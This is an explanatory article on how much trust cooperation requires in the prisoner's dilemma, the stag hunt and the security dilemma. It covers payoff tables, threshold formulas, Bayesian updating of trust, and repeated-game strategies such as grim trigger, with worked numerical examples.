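# How much trust cooperation requires in the prisoner's dilemma and the security dilemma

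## What are the two dilemmas, and what does trust mean in them?

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In the security dilemma, a situation in international politics, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, and the other state's response then makes the first less safe. In both dilemmas, the two parties would gain from cooperating, but either can come to harm if it cooperates alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can express as a probability how confident each party must be in the other before cooperating makes sense. Depending on a few of the game's payoffs, a fairly modest probability may be enough, or even certainty may be too little.

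### The payoff tables

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, a research organisation that hoped to apply game theory to nuclear strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker gave the puzzle its name and story to explain it to an audience of psychologists. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

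Four letters stand for what a player can get. T, for temptation, is the payoff for defecting alone; R, for reward, is the payoff when both cooperate; P, for punishment, is the payoff when both defect; and S, for sucker, is the payoff for cooperating alone. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T is greater than R, R greater than P, and P greater than S. With T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, the table looks like this, player A's payoff coming first in each cell:

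| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A gets more by defecting in either case, so game theorists call defecting a dominant strategy. B's position is the same, so both defect and each gets 1, when each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the argument requires only that each player know his own payoffs, so A does not have to guess what B will do or know what B wants.

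The order of the four payoffs is enough to produce the dilemma, but many authors also require R to be at least half the sum of T and S. That condition holds here, because two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

The stag hunt is older. In his *Discourse on Inequality* of 1755, Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them can run off and catch a hare alone. A stag hunt is a game in which R is greater than T and P is greater than S, so that each player prefers to match the other's move. With R=2, T=1, P=0 and S=−1:

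| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| A defects | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

These numbers follow the ranking that the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the hunters when he brought the story into the study of war. In Jervis (1978), *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the hunter's preferences, from best to worst, are to share the stag, to chase a rabbit while the others stay at their posts, to chase rabbits along with everyone else, and to wait at his post while someone else chases a rabbit.

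Neither move is dominant here. If B cooperates, A does better by cooperating (2 against 1), and if B defects, A does better by defecting (0 against −1). A player's best reply is the move that gives that player the highest payoff against a given move by the other. Two strategies that are best replies to each other form a Nash equilibrium, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone, as Slantchev (2014) explains in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both players defect. The stag hunt has two equilibria without randomising, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. (It also has one in which each player randomises, which most writers on conflict leave aside.) Both hunters prefer the stag, but if each expects the other to go after a hare, each is right to go after one too.

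### Where the security dilemma comes from

The term "security dilemma" goes back to John Herz. His *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) describes groups that live alongside one another with no higher authority over them. Such groups fear attack, so they gather power to protect themselves. This makes their neighbours less secure, and the neighbours prepare for the worst. Herz called this "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation", and it can begin even if no group wants conquest.

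The historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same idea independently in 1951 and called it "Hobbesian fear". He saw no prospect of statesmen and diplomats overcoming their mutual suspicion. Herz disagreed, according to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, a study of Herz's thought. The debate continues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, where Rosato (2026) argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always drives them to compete.

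Most later writers use Jervis's definition of the security dilemma, in which many of the means a state uses to make itself safer make others less safe. Within a country, he noted, people can protect themselves by putting bars on their windows or moving to a quieter street without threatening others. States have fewer such options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy inevitably threatened any country with a coast, a colony or a merchant fleet. Before the First World War, British ministers clearly saw that a superior German fleet would expose Britain to invasion. The Germans saw just as clearly that their trade and colonies would be vulnerable to the British fleet in any quarrel, but British ministers often overlooked this.

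### Why the choice of game matters

Scholars disagree about which of the two tables describes this situation. Jervis printed both and thought much could be learned from either, provided the prisoner's dilemma is repeated. A course on MIT OpenCourseWare lists the security dilemma as an example of the prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that the best strategy for both the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War was to keep building weapons. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, a survey of theories of conflict, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) note that "security dilemma" is used inconsistently and reserve it for games like the stag hunt.

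Confidence in a rival can change a state's decision in the stag hunt but not in a single prisoner's dilemma. A state that is certain its rival will disarm still arms in the prisoner's dilemma, because a payoff of 5 is better than 3, but disarms in the stag hunt, because 2 is better than 1. If players cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they may do so because they fear retaliation rather than because they think well of each other. The MIT course explains the arms race by saying that neither superpower could be sure the other was not building weapons. That explanation fits the stag hunt better, since a state in a single prisoner's dilemma would arm even if it were sure.

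In practice it can be hard to tell which game two states are in. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum in which W. G. Nicholson considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost (T). If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off (S). If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would have been spent (P). Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. He never considered the case in which neither side built (R), and Jervis observes that this omission strongly biased the analysis. It also makes it impossible to tell which game Britain was playing, because the two games differ in how a player ranks R against T. If Britain preferred having no railways to being the only one to build, its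 decision should have depended on how likely Russia was to hold back, but the memorandum gave no reason to estimate that likelihood.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict under anarchy, and that a security dilemma, as commonly defined, need not have the consequences people ascribe to it. The criticism is partly justified for the basic payoff tables, in which two players choose once, simultaneously, between two moves, and each knows exactly what the other wants. Governments seldom have that knowledge about a rival, and most theorists now use a version of the stag hunt in which each player is unsure what the other wants.

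### Trust in motives and trust in conduct

The political scientist Andrew Kydd did much to formalise that model. His 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, as quoted in Wheeler (2008), defines trust as the belief that "the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own ...". In the tables' notation, trusting someone means believing that R is greater than T for that person. Since beliefs come in degrees, trust can be expressed as a probability between 0 and 1.

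This is a belief about what the other side wants. In everyday talk, trust is often a belief about what the other side will do, and some scholarly definitions also treat it that way. E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* prefers one such definition, from Lars Svendsen, in which to trust is to act as if some predictable future will come about, without having predicted it on wholly rational grounds. People usually hold the two beliefs together, but they can hold one without the other.

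Suppose two neighbouring states have the payoffs in the stag hunt table, and each knows for certain that the other does. Trust in Kydd's sense is then complete. But each has armed every year for decades and expects the other to arm again this year. Given that expectation, disarming would bring −1 and arming brings 0, so both arm. Each has predicted the other's choice correctly, and neither is mistaken about the other's motives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that when the players choose simultaneously, mutual hostility is an equilibrium however high the level of trust.

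Theorists differ over how seriously to take the all-defect equilibrium. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, a laboratory test of Kydd's model, follow Kydd in setting it aside because players who trust each other enough are unlikely to settle on defection when they could settle on something better. They add that in their two-round game, cooperating in the first round helps the players coordinate in the second. That second argument does not apply to players who choose only once. For them, a given level of trust is "enough" only if a trustworthy opponent will in fact cooperate. Under that condition, and if untrustworthy opponents are sure to defect, the probability that the other side is trustworthy equals the probability that it will cooperate. Without that condition, high trust makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

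One can also confidently expect cooperation from a player without trusting him at all in Kydd's sense. A player who would prefer to exploit a partner may cooperate for now, to keep a profitable relationship going or to encourage the partner to risk more later.

A deeper objection is that none of this is trust. Wheeler draws on the philosopher Martin Hollis, who argued that people who simply pursue their own utility can never pass up a profitable chance to exploit someone, whereas trust requires people willing to forgo their own advantage. In Kydd's model the trustworthy player forgoes nothing, since R already exceeds T. Part of this disagreement is about what payoffs measure. They need not measure selfish gain, so a person who keeps promises at some material loss can appear in the table as someone for whom R is greater than T. The model cannot explain why anyone has such preferences. Kydd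 takes them as given and works out what another player should do when unsure of them.

### Types, and how beliefs change

Game theorists handle this uncertainty by supposing that each player belongs to one of several types, where a type is a set of preferences that the player knows and the other does not. Two are enough here. The trustworthy type has the preferences of the stag hunt; among states it is a security seeker, content with what it has. The untrustworthy type prefers exploiting the other to cooperating with it, and among states it is greedy or expansionist. Yoder and Haynes use the following payoffs in setting out the model:

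| Payoff | Trustworthy type | Untrustworthy type |
|---|---|---|
| T (defects alone) | 1 | 2 |
| R (both cooperate) | 2 | 1 |
| P (both defect) | 0 | 0 |
| S (cooperates alone) | −1 | −1 |

The two types differ only in that their values for R and T are swapped. Both lose the same amount if the other side exploits them, so caution alone is weak evidence of a player's motives. The untrustworthy type's payoffs, in the right-hand column, have the same order as in a prisoner's dilemma, though the numbers are smaller than in the earlier table, so defecting is its dominant strategy. A trustworthy player who knew she was facing that type would defect too, to get 0 rather than −1. If she knew she was facing another trustworthy player, she could cooperate and hope for 2. She doesn't know which type she is facing, and her trust is the probability she assigns to the other player being trustworthy. Her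 trust threshold is the lowest probability at which she should risk cooperating, and it can be calculated from the payoffs.

Trust can change with new evidence, and Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change. Suppose a state thinks there is a 60% chance that its neighbour is trustworthy. The neighbour now faces a minor test, such as whether to pull a garrison back from the border. Suppose also that trustworthy states pass this test 90% of the time and untrustworthy ones 30% of the time. Out of 100 such neighbours, 54 of the 60 trustworthy ones and 12 of the 40 untrustworthy ones would withdraw the garrison. Trustworthy states make 54 of these 66 withdrawals, so a state that sees the garrison leave should raise its trust from 60% to 54/66, or about 82%. If the garrison stays, the neighbour is one of the 6 trustworthy or 28 untrustworthy states that fail the test, and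 trust should fall to 6/34, or about 18%.

In general, if t is the initial level of trust, a the probability that a trustworthy player would act as observed, and b the probability that an untrustworthy one would, then

new trust = (t × a) / (t × a + (1 − t) × b).

The belief changes because a and b differ. If untrustworthy states also withdrew 90% of the time, the withdrawal would have left trust at 60%. If they never withdrew, a single withdrawal would have raised it to 100%.

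The rule assumes that the neighbour's type does not change while the evidence accumulates. This may not hold for states because, as Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors or even their own later selves. A government that is sincerely content today may not be content in ten years, so a careful state would give less weight to older evidence about motives.

If t starts at 0, the formula returns 0 whatever the other side does, so a state that began by ruling out good intentions could never learn otherwise. This matters for offensive realism, which holds that states can never be confident of one another's intentions and must act as if they were certain of hostility. Yoder and Haynes object that rational states could not follow this policy, because they could not ignore informative evidence about their rivals. With the figures from the garrison example, a state that started with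 only 5% trust would reach about 14% after one withdrawal and 32% after a second, if the two tests were independent.

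## How much trust does a single act of cooperation require?

To find the trust threshold, we compare a player's expected payoff from cooperating with her expected payoff from defecting. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. If trustworthy opponents will cooperate and untrustworthy ones will defect, p is also her trust in the other player. The calculation is short when two players meet once and choose at the same time.

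### The threshold in the stag hunt

If she cooperates, she gets R with probability p and S with probability 1 − p. If she defects, she gets T with probability p and P with probability 1 − p. Cooperating is the better choice when

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

R − T is what she gains by cooperating rather than defecting if the other player cooperates. For the hunters, it is how much better a share of the stag is than a hare caught while the other man waits at his post. P − S is what she loses by cooperating rather than defecting if the other player defects, or how much worse it is to wait alone than to have gone after a hare as well. Solving for p gives the threshold:

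p > (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

With R=2, T=1, P=0 and S=−1, both differences equal 1, so the threshold is 1/2. A hunter who thinks the other is more likely than not to stay at his post should stay too.

The order of the payoffs distinguishes the two games, but the threshold also depends on how far apart the payoffs are. If being left alone became worse, so that S fell from −1 to −3, the threshold would rise to 3/4. If instead the stag became more valuable, so that R rose from 2 to 4, the threshold would fall to 1/4.

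The benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection, R − P, does not appear in the formula. Adding 10 to both R and T makes mutual cooperation worth 12 instead of 2, while mutual defection is still worth 0. The threshold stays at 1/2 because the advantage of cooperating with a cooperator is still 1. Two states with a large common interest in peace may therefore need as much trust as two states with a small one.

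The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two rules for a player who has no idea what p is. One, the principle of indifference, is to treat the other player's moves as equally likely. She should then defect whenever T + P is greater than R + S, or equivalently, whenever the threshold is above 1/2. Game theorists call mutual defection the risk-dominant equilibrium in such a game. In the encyclopedia's stag hunt, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and waiting alone for the stag is worth 0. The threshold is 3/4, so a hunter who follows the rule should take the hare. In the running example, the two sums are equal, so the rule gives no answer.

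The other rule, maximin, is to choose the move whose worst result is least bad. A player who follows it in a stag hunt always defects, since S is the lowest payoff. But hunters have no reason to want the worst for each other, and according to the encyclopedia, maximin is better suited to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

Cooperation in a larger group requires much more confidence in each member. Suppose ten hunters face the payoffs from the running example, and a single deserter spoils the hunt. Each hunter needs at least an even chance that all nine others will stay. If their decisions are independent, that requires about 93% confidence in each of them.

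### Why the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma has no threshold

The same comparison applies to the prisoner's dilemma, but R − T is now negative. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if p(R − T) is greater than (1 − p)(P − S). No probability p satisfies this condition, because the left side is never above zero and the right side is never below it. With T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, a cooperator expects 3p and a defector expects 1 + 4p, which is always more.

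| Chance that the other cooperates | Stag hunt: cooperate | Stag hunt: defect | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | Prisoner's dilemma: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 100% | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

In the stag hunt the two columns cross at 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma they never meet, and with these payoffs the advantage of defecting grows from 1 to 2 as confidence in the other player rises. Someone certain of the other's cooperation has the most to gain by exploiting it. (Putting these payoffs into the threshold formula gives −1, which is not a probability.)

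The calculation assumes that p is the same whichever move she makes. Some philosophers reject this assumption when the players think alike, because her own choice is then evidence about the other's. If two players of the running game make the same move with probability q, a player who reasons this way expects 3q from cooperating and 5 − 4q from defecting, and should cooperate if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. The usual answer is that her choice does not cause the other player's, so defecting is still dominant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both views still have committed defenders. The standard analysis takes the causal view, under which a threshold appears only if the game changes.

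### When the other side moves second

One such change is to let the players move in turn, so that the second sees what the first has done. David Hume described the problem with two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would profit from the other's help, but the first farmer has no reason to return the favour once his own harvest is in. His neighbour foresees this and does not help, so both lose their harvests.

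Suppose, however, that some second movers would return the favour. If the first mover cooperates, she gets R from a partner who reciprocates and S from one who does not. If she defects, the partner defects too and she gets P. She should cooperate when pR + (1 − p)S is greater than P, or

p > (P − S) / (R − S).

In the prisoner's dilemma used here, this threshold is 1/3. T is not in this formula because the first mover can no longer exploit her partner, who will see her defect and respond. She still needs some reason to think p is above zero. If she knows that her partner cares only about the payoffs in the table, she also knows that he will respond to her cooperation by taking 5 rather than 3, so Hume's conclusion still holds.

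The formula also assumes that the partner would punish a defection. If some second movers would cooperate regardless, defecting becomes more tempting, even for the player who moves first. Suppose a fifth of second movers would do so. Defecting then has a one in five chance of earning 5, and cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if more than another two-fifths of second movers are reciprocators. The share of partners who would return cooperation must therefore be above 60%, rather than 33%.

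The sociologist J. S. Coleman stated the first mover's rule in terms of odds in 1990. As James (2001) restates it in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, a person should trust when the odds that the other is trustworthy, p/(1 − p), are greater than L/G, where L is the potential loss and G the potential gain. In the payoff letters, L is P − S and G is R − P, both measured from what the first mover would have had without trusting. In the running game, L is 1 and G is 2, so she needs odds better than 1 to 2, which again means a probability above 1/3. The rule explains why someone may trust one of two people with equally good reputations and not the other, because more may be at stake with one of them.

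Experimenters use a simple version of this situation, the trust game. *Heuristic Trust* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two players start with 100 dirhams each. The first can keep the money or give all of it to the second, in which case the experimenter quadruples it. The second then has 500 dirhams and can keep everything or split it equally, 250 each. The first player risks 100 to gain 150, so Coleman's rule gives a threshold of 2/5.

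Snijders and Keren's 1999 version of the rule, which James also describes, uses utilities instead of sums of money, so it can count a player's regret at having trusted the wrong person. If regret lowered S from 0 to −1 in the running game, the first mover's threshold would rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

### When exploitation carries a moral cost

A threshold can also appear with simultaneous moves if a player feels guilty about exploiting someone. Suppose guilt reduces her payoff from T to T − m when she defects on a cooperator. In the running prisoner's dilemma, T − R is 2, so she still prefers to exploit if m is less than 2. If m is more than 2, she prefers mutual cooperation and her payoffs are those of a stag hunt. The stag hunt formula then applies with T − m in place of T, giving a threshold of 1/2 when m is 3 and 1/4 when m is 5.

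In *Belief Diversity and Cooperation*, Lukyanov and Li (2025) study a version with honest and strategic players. Honest players always cooperate. Strategic players choose whether to cooperate, and guilt imposes a moral cost on them only if they defect on an honest partner. R is 1, P is 0, and S is a loss that varies between players, each of whom knows only their own. The moral cost is greater than T − R, so a strategic player who was sure of facing an honest partner would cooperate.

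Trust here is the probability that the partner is honest. Consider a strategic player who expects every partner to cooperate, honest or not. He gets R by cooperating. By defecting he gets T, minus m times the probability that the partner is honest. He therefore cooperates if that probability is above

(T − R) / m.

In one of Lukyanov and Li's illustrations, T is 3 and m is 50, so the critical level is 4%. Above that level, there is an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates, but if the possible losses are large, there may also be equilibria in which some strategic players defect. Below it, the only strategic players who cooperate are those who would lose little if their partner defected. They become less willing to cooperate as other strategic players become more willing, because a partner who is likely to cooperate but unlikely to be honest is a good target for exploitation. Above the critical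 level, one player's willingness to cooperate encourages the other's.

This reversal explains their main result, which concerns whether players know each other's beliefs. With T=3 and m=10, the critical level is 20%. Assume the loss from cooperating alone is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Solving the model's equations shows that if both players put the chance of an honest partner at 10%, and this is common knowledge, a third of strategic players cooperate. If each player instead knows only his own belief and thinks the other's could be anything from 0 to 100%, no strategic player with a belief of 10% cooperates. At a belief of 19%, all strategic players cooperate if beliefs are private, but only about 89% do if beliefs are common knowledge.

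This happens because private beliefs change how likely a player thinks a strategic partner is to cooperate. When beliefs are private, the partner may well be an optimist, and a strategic partner cooperates about 82% of the time on average, so a player with only 10% trust is tempted to defect. If he knew that his partner was equally pessimistic, he would expect a strategic partner to cooperate only a third of the time and would have less to gain by defecting. A player with 19% trust expects a strategic partner to cooperate 82% of the time when beliefs are private and 89% when they are common, so private beliefs make defecting slightly less tempting for him.

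Lukyanov and Li also show that raising one player's trust can make the other cooperate less. This happens when the first player's trust is already above the critical level, the other's is below it, and both know this. A player's own threshold therefore does not determine how the pair will behave.

*The Trust Paradox* (James 2001), a survey of economic work on trust, warns that such models risk circularity, because a theorist who is free to add any preference can produce any outcome. James gives more credit to models that explain where the preference comes from. In one of these, by the economist Robert Frank, honest people can partly recognise one another and so do well by working together, which keeps honesty in the population. But such processes take generations, or at least repeated exposure. In a single meeting, a player's moral reluctance to defect has to be there already, and the other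 player can only estimate it.

### Gambetta's account of trust

The sociologist Diego Gambetta included a threshold in his definition of trust. He wrote in his 1988 essay "Can We Trust Trust?" that calling someone trustworthy implies that the probability of his acting in a way that benefits us, or at least does no harm, is "high enough for us to consider engaging in some form of cooperation". This probability is subjective, a measure of how strongly one person expects something. Unlike Kydd's definition, Gambetta's concerns conduct rather than motives, so it fits the formulas above directly.

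The amount of trust needed to cooperate depends on the payoffs, and the definition does not specify it. The same degree of trust can justify lending someone a bicycle but not a house.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, agree that trust comes in degrees while the decision to rely on someone is yes or no, but they object to treating the degree as just a number. They argue that the probability rests on beliefs about the other person's competence, willingness and morals, and that these beliefs affect what one does next. A father who wonders whether a young man can safely walk his daughter home asks his son what the young man is like, not how probable an assault is. Two builders may each have a 70% chance of finishing a job, one because he is unskilled and the other because he is dishonest. Coleman's rule treats them alike, but closer supervision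 might help only with the dishonest one.

This is a good reason to ask where a probability comes from, but it does not show that the threshold is wrong. After the father hears about the young man's character, he still has to decide whether the risk is small enough.

In a passage quoted in Allegra Lab's *trust a pragmatics of social life*, Gambetta writes that trusting someone can bring about the behaviour that seems to be a precondition for trust. If people behave better when someone relies on them, the first mover should base her decision on the probability that her partner will reciprocate once she has trusted him. This may be higher than any estimate drawn from how he behaves when nobody trusts him.

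### Deciding without knowing the odds

James points out that Coleman's rule and the version by Snijders and Keren turn a probability into a decision but do not supply the probability. He adds that they leave out alternatives to trust, such as insurance, litigation and supervision. In his own model, an employer can either trust a worker or pay to monitor him. If the first mover in the running prisoner's dilemma could similarly give up 1 from her payoff to make sure that her partner reciprocated, she would be certain of 2. Trusting him without supervision would then make sense only if 3p were above 2, so her threshold for unsupervised trust would be 2/3 instead of 1/3.

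Krueger and his co-authors take the first complaint further. They distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not, and classify trust between strangers as a case of uncertainty. A person who meets someone once, and cannot talk to him or look into his past, has little basis for estimating any probability. They conclude that nobody can make such decisions optimally, and propose ten heuristics, simple rules that use little information and do reasonably well.

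Several of these rules give a rough estimate of p. In social projection, a person asks what she would do in the other's place and assumes that he would do the same. Since most people resemble most other people, this works better than tossing a coin, but only slightly, because she has to imagine herself in a different role and then assume that the stranger resembles her. A related rule is to trust people who seem close or similar, though this may give outsiders less trust than they deserve. She can also copy what most people do, or ask friends whether they would trust the person. Such advice is most useful to someone whose hopes have biased her judgment, but people usually change their minds only when a strong majority disagrees with them.

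Other rules concern the decision itself. One is to trust completely or not at all, because trustees tend to return more than the trustor invested only when the trustor invested everything. Another is to follow the default, which saves effort but has little to do with whether the partner is trustworthy. Evans and colleagues changed the game so that the money started with the trustee and the trustor had to take back whatever she did not want to invest. Tired players trusted more in this version than in the usual one, because they left more of the money where it was.

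People deciding whether to trust look closely at their own payoffs and neglect the other person's, a rule that Krueger and colleagues call egocentrism. The threshold formula helps to explain what goes wrong with this rule. People can work out the threshold from their own payoffs alone, but the probability of reciprocation depends on the other person's payoffs, above all on how much the trustee would gain by keeping everything. Snijders and Keren found in experiments that trustees are less likely to honour trust when betrayal pays more. A trustor who ignores this may compare the right threshold with the wrong probability.

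Simple rules can work because a player only needs to know whether the chance of reciprocation is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 1/3, someone who thinks the chance is between 50% and 80% can cooperate without a more precise estimate. The rules are weakest when the range of her estimate includes the threshold, or when the other side has an interest in misleading her, since a swindler can appear similar, friendly and well recommended. Krueger and colleagues warn that the rules can do more harm than good when there are clear signs against trusting.

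One of their rules recommends trusting even when the odds look slightly unfavourable, because people who never trust get no evidence that could correct their suspicion. Gambetta had given the same reason for what he called trusting trust. According to *Socio-inspired ICT* (2013), which reviews his essay, he recommended acting as if one trusted until firmer beliefs could form. He also saw that this might not be enough, because nobody wants to go first if they think the risk is high.

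A first mover in the running prisoner's dilemma who puts the chance of reciprocation at 25% expects a payoff of 0.75 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she gives up 0.25 on average to find out whether her partner will reciprocate. If she will never deal with him or anyone like him again, the knowledge is worth nothing to her and she should defect. If she expects to meet him many times, it may be worth more than the 0.25 she gives up.

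## How does repeated play change the amount of trust needed?

In a single prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous moves, no degree of confidence in the other player makes cooperating the better choice. If the two players will probably meet again, each can make her later moves depend on what the other did earlier. A player who defects now may then lose more in future cooperation than she gains by defecting. This gives her a reason to cooperate only if she cares enough about the future and is confident enough that her partner will respond to what she does.

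### Grim trigger

A player using the grim trigger strategy cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. Patient players can sustain cooperation in this way. According to Friedman and Oprea, in *A Continuous Dilemma*, John Nash was apparently the first to point this out, in private correspondence that Flood quoted in 1952.

Let d be the probability, after each round, that there will be another. The game then lasts 1/(1 − d) rounds on average, which is two rounds when d is 0.5 and ten when d is 0.9. d can also measure patience. A player who is sure of another round but values a payoff in it at 90% of the same payoff now makes the same calculation as a player who sees a 10% chance that the game will end.

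Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. A player who always cooperates gets R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1 − d). A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + dP/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d),

which simplifies to

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, cooperating with a partner who plays grim trigger is at least as good as defecting only if the continuation probability, d, is at least 2/4, or 1/2. At d=1/2, both choices give an expected total payoff of 6. At d=0.75, cooperating gives 12 and defecting gives 8. If d is below 1/2, a player should defect even if she is certain that her partner is playing grim trigger.

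Mutual cooperation is easier to sustain when its reward, R, is larger. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) uses a game in which T is 7 and P is 2. If this game is repeated, grim trigger needs a continuation probability of at least 0.8 when R is 3, but only 0.2 when R is 6.

Theorists use grim trigger as a benchmark because it has the harshest possible punishment. It can therefore support cooperation at lower values of d than any other strategy, as Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2023) explain in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is more forgiving. A player who defects once against tit for tat and then returns to cooperating gets 5 and then 0, instead of the 3 and 3 from steady cooperation. Deterring this in the running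 game requires d to be at least 2/3.

### Doubt about the partner's strategy

If d is at least 1/2, it is an equilibrium for both players to use grim trigger. But it is also an equilibrium, for any value of d, for both to defect in every round. Friedman and Oprea connect this with the folk theorem, a general result that sufficiently patient players can sustain many different outcomes in equilibrium. Even if a player knows all the payoffs, and knows that her partner knows them too, she cannot tell from the payoffs which equilibrium he expects.

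Suppose she thinks he plays grim trigger with probability p and always defects with probability 1 − p, and is choosing between the same two strategies herself. At d=0.75, her expected totals are:

| Her strategy | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 12 | 3 |
| Always defect | 8 | 4 |

This is a stag hunt, an observation Boczoń and her co-authors credit to Blonski and Spagnolo. She does better by matching her partner, getting 12 rather than 8 if the partner plays grim trigger and 4 rather than 3 if the partner always defects. The threshold formula for the stag hunt therefore applies to the totals. She loses 1 by playing grim trigger against a partner who always defects and gains 4 by playing it against a partner who does the same, so she needs to believe the chance that her partner will play it is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

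The general formula comes from the same comparison. Grim trigger has an expected total of

pR/(1 − d) + (1 − p)(S + dP/(1 − d)),

and always defecting has an expected total of

p(T + dP/(1 − d)) + (1 − p)P/(1 − d).

Multiplying both by 1 − d and solving for p shows that grim trigger is better when

p > (1 − d)(P − S) / ((1 − d)(P − S) + R − (1 − d)T − dP).

In the running game the right-hand side is (1 − d)/(3d − 1).

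| Continuation probability d | Average number of rounds | Belief needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 20 | about 0.03 |

The threshold falls quickly because a longer game raises the gain from meeting a cooperative partner but not the loss from meeting a defector. A grim trigger player who meets a defector loses P − S in the first round and defects from the second round on, so her loss doesn't grow. At d = 0.9 she still risks only 1, but her possible gain has risen to 16.

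In repeated play, a larger benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection, R − P, lowers the threshold because a defector gives up that benefit in every later round. In a single stag hunt, R − P has no effect on the threshold. Adding 10 to both R and T in the running game lowers the belief needed at d=0.75 from 20% to about 3%. Two states that expect to keep dealing with each other therefore need less trust when their common interest in peace is larger.

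The sucker's payoff S affects how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate, but not the minimum continuation probability at which grim trigger is an equilibrium. If S fell from 0 to −3, that minimum would stay at d=0.5, but at d=0.75 the confidence needed would rise from 20% to 50%.

Experimenters call this threshold the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) define it as the highest probability of facing a grim trigger player at which always defecting is still optimal. A larger basin means that a wider range of beliefs leads a player to defect. In the running game, its size is 1/2 when d is 0.6. At higher values of d, grim trigger is risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to use either strategy. Their survey of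 experiments found high rates of cooperation only where the basin was small.

The calculation considers only two strategies, and the threshold is low because the cooperative one is grim trigger. A more patient player would cooperate in the first two rounds whatever her partner did, and only then start to punish defection. Against a partner who always defects, at d=0.75, she expects to lose 1.75 instead of the 1 she would lose with grim trigger, which raises her threshold from 20% to about 30%.

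### When the players know which round is the last

Grim trigger works only if there may always be another round. If both players know they will play exactly 100 rounds, neither can be punished for defecting in the last one, so both defect in it. Since nothing they do in the ninety-ninth round can change that, they defect in that round as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Nash had also seen this. But in experiments with a fixed number of rounds, people often cooperate for many of them.

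Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt is enough to stop this reasoning. Suppose one player thinks there is a 10% chance that her partner is committed to playing tit for tat whatever his interests. She could cooperate until he first defects and then defect for the rest of the game. Compared with mutual defection throughout, she gains 2 in every round if he is committed and loses at most 1 in total if he is not. Over n rounds her expected gain is at least 0.2n − 0.9, which is positive if the game has at least five rounds. In a long game, she therefore has a better option than defecting throughout.

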